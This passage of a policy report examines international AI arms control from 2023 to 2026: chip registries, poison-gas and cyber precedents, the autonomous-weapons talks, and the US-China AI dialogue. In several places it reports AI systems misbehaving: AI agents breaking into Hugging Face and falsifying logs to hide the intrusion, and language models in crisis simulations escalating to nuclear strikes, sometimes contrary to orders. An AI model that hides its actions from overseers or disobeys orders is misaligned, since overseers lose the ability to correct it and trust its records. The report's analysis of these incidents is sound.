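Barnett, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that governments may lose the option of limiting AI without noticing. Chips spread, efficiency improves, and economies come to depend on AI, while companies that profit from it lobby against limits. Nobody can say in advance which of these changes will put limits out of reach. He recommends preparations that cost little now, such as requiring new chips to report their location and encouraging small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips. His institute wants a halt and so has reason to stress urgency, but governments that reject a halt could still use a registry to enforce export controls or warn each other of large training runs.

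Tracking new chips looks achievable while so few factories make them. Monitoring large declared sites is plausible with several years of engineering. Verification is weakest at finding small hidden sites, which matters more as the threshold falls. An agreement made soon could probably slow the largest projects for a few years. A much longer delay would require limits on chip production or research that burden civilians far more, and the agreement would have to take effect before anyone trains the model it is meant to prevent.

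## 2023 to 2026: rules on the use of AI and what states have agreed

Governments can also agree to ban certain uses of AI without restricting chips or models. In 1925, states banned the use of poison gas after finding no way to control the chemicals. A ban on use requires no chip registry and places no burden on hospitals or banks. Other states can often detect violations from their effects, such as the victims of a gas attack, but only after the harm is done.

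### When restraint on use has held

In the Second World War, the main European armies stockpiled gas but did not use it on each other's troops. Each expected retaliation in kind, and the rule was easy to follow. Schelling later pointed out that "no gas" is a simpler rule for enemies to share than "some gas", because they don't have to discuss how much to allow.

In March 1984, during Iraq's war against Iran, UN experts examined Iranian casualties and confirmed that mustard gas and tabun had caused their injuries. Iraq went on using gas for another four years. Iran could not retaliate with gas on the same scale, and governments that feared an Iranian victory did little to punish Iraq.

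The closest precedent for AI is the September 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping that neither government would break into companies' computers to steal trade secrets for its own firms. Both governments kept their hackers and tools, and the deal did not cover ordinary spying. The United States had threatened sanctions, and private security firms could often recognise Chinese intruders by their methods. One firm reported in 2016 that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, though the fall had begun about a year before the deal. By 2018, during a trade war, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

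Restraint has thus depended on whether outsiders could identify violators and whether anyone was willing to punish them. Revulsion did not protect the Iranians, though it does make violations more politically damaging.

### Whether AI offers the same conditions

AI makes it harder to establish who is responsible for a cyberattack. In July 2026, during what the American broadcaster VOA describes as a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, ran on OpenAI's models and tried to hide the intrusion by falsifying logs. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, investigators might have traced them to an American company but would still not have known whether the American government intended the attack.

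A rule that humans must make military decisions is harder still to check, because a missile leaves the same crater whether an officer or a program chose the target. The victim can identify the army that fired but not how it made the decision. Such a rule therefore lacks the main advantage of limiting conduct, which is that the effects reveal a violation. Inspectors would need records from the command system, which are among a state's most closely guarded secrets and which the state could alter. Rules about targets are easier to check. For example, a hospital knows when an attack has shut down its computers, whether or not the attacker used AI.

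Governments might keep humans in charge for their own safety, whatever their rivals do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A later study of 12 newer models found that better reasoning did not remove the danger and that models sometimes launched nuclear strikes contrary to orders. These were simulations with models that are now out of date, so they are weak evidence of how a real command system would behave, but they still give military commanders a self-interested reason for caution.

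Pressure to decide quickly works against human control. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, notes that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies. He expects commanders under pressure to rely on its recommendations unless someone has defined which decisions people must make. An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike has little real control over it. The submarine rule of 1936 failed under similar pressure, because obeying it meant giving up a military advantage.

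People are most repelled by machines that choose whom to kill and much less by software that sorts intelligence reports or finds flaws in a network, although such software may prove more important militarily.

### What exists on paper

States have accepted several rules and procedures since 2023. None provides for inspection.

| Measure | Who accepted it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, without China or Russia | None |
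| Statement on nuclear decisions, November 2024 | The United States and China | None |
| UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, from 2023 | Large majorities of UN members | Recommendations only |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The United States and China | A political commitment, in separate texts |
| Mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | The conference of a 128-member weapons convention | A decision to draft rules, with their status left open |
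| Human role in military decisions, November 2026 | The United States and China, according to an American official | None, and no agreed text |

The United States launched the political declaration in February 2023 and issued the final version that November. Governments that endorse it agree to test their military AI, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

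President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Peru in November 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* cites this agreement as a precedent in its account of the 2026 talks. The statement covers only the final decision, so a president who relied on an AI system's warning of an attack and ordered a launch within minutes would still comply.

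The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A second resolution, a year later, opened consultations in New York. Such resolutions do not bind governments, but the votes show how many governments want a rule. In October 2026, 163 states supported a call in the Assembly's disarmament committee to negotiate one.

The strongest legal limits on military AI come from older law that does not mention it. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that these duties already apply to autonomous weapons.

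### The autonomous-weapons talks

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human approval. It need not use AI, and many drones are not autonomous because a pilot chooses each target. The definition depends on what the weapon does, so adding target-recognition software to a commercial drone can make it an autonomous weapon without changing its appearance.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members, who decide by consensus, opened a review conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026 that ended early on 21 November without a binding agreement. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and about 100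 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure forced officials to cancel several formal meetings that week.

The conference settled for a two-year mandate, under which a group of government experts will draft an instrument and recommend its legal status. The group could recommend a binding protocol. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed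 opportunity. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest.

Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would have accepted a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, even though it is at war and relies heavily on drones. China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. It defines such weapons so narrowly that few real systems would qualify.

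The majority could instead write a treaty elsewhere, as states did in 1997 after the same consensus rule had blocked a ban on anti-personnel landmines. More than 160 countries joined that ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. By early 2026, five members near Russia had left because they feared an invasion. An autonomous weapons treaty made this way might strengthen public revulsion at the weapons, but at first it would mainly bind states that do not lead in the technology.

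### The American-Chinese dialogue

Washington and Beijing have chosen to exchange information before trying to agree on limits. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, call such steps confidence-building measures. They think it may be too early for formal limits because governments are still working out AI's proper role in their national security.

On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he left chip export controls out of the proposal. China's commerce ministry called the talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI and said they were part of the countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

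Five days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" between the two countries on the technology's benefits and dangers (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). They would hold the next exchange by November and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not refer only to systems far beyond human ability.

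China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel but kept using the term "artificial intelligence". The White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term. The ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

Neither government has publicly defined an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has announced who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Specialists disagree about what would trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent entering computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.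 Triolo's threshold would produce many more alerts and reveal more about how often companies lose control of their models.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. That threshold was easier to apply because both sides knew what a detonation was. A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

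### What November produced

On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue would cover how to test models as well as the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told an American television channel that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He counted this among the main achievements of the trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

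The two phrases do not mean the same thing. Taken literally, "any military decisions" would forbid some warships' existing practice of letting guns fire at incoming missiles without human approval. A rule covering only "major" decisions could exempt almost everything short of starting a war. A commander might also satisfy the rule by approving a whole operation once and leaving hundreds of individual strikes to software. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement.

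China's published account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the report doesn't mention military decisions. Beijing may accept Bessent's description without wanting to publish it, or Bessent may have made a broad remark sound like a commitment. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

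Taiwan's United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed the separate exchange promised for November would take place on the 27th. There is no confirmed public account of that meeting, so it is uncertain whether it took place or produced anything. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither government's published remarks describe agreed testing methods or a working alert channel.

Both armed forces are expanding their use of AI. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, notes that the Pentagon announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its AI and drone forces. This expansion would be hard to reconcile with a broad rule, but it does not contradict a narrow one about major operations.

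### Would China use an agreement to catch up?

The US government wants dialogue on AI without international control. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that talks must not "drift toward global governance". China welcomes the dialogue but wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A UN system would also give China more influence than one designed by American companies and officials. Both governments have reason to keep dangerous abilities from others. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested talks on uncontrollable AI agents and on the spread of cyber and biological weapons abilities to non-state groups. A similar shared interest between the superpowers in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons helped produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

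In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Slower progress would reduce the leading companies' sales, but if everyone slowed down, it would also protect their lead over smaller competitors.

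The usual objection to a slowdown is that China would benefit most. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign an agreement, cheat and overtake the United States. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by VOA, thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. A follower can learn from the leader's published work and products, so a leader that stops gives up an advantage it may never recover.

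This is a serious argument against an unverifiable pause in training, but a weak one against the rules that the two governments have discussed. Requiring an officer to approve a major attack does not slow down any laboratory. Bessent, who insists that the United States must stay ahead, says that the military understanding has "nothing to do with competition". Incident alerts are riskier, because explaining how an agent escaped could reveal what it can do. Chan suggests starting with technical information that gives away nothing sensitive.

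Supporters of a pause can reply that without an agreement China is free to catch up anyway. A verified pause would bind both countries, and the United States could keep its chip controls while it lasted. This argument depends on monitors being able to discover a secret programme before it overtook the leader. China, by contrast, worries that a pause would lock in the American lead, much as the Soviet Union feared Baruch's plan would. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department added to that worry by tightening controls on chips and on Chinese companies' remote use of them.

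### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It is not arms control, because no foreign government is a party and the reported terms do not limit how the American armed forces use AI.

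The accord could still help the channel with China. Triolo argues that neither government can warn the other reliably until its own companies have to report serious incidents. American auditors might learn of such incidents early, but under a voluntary accord the company decides whether to tell the government.
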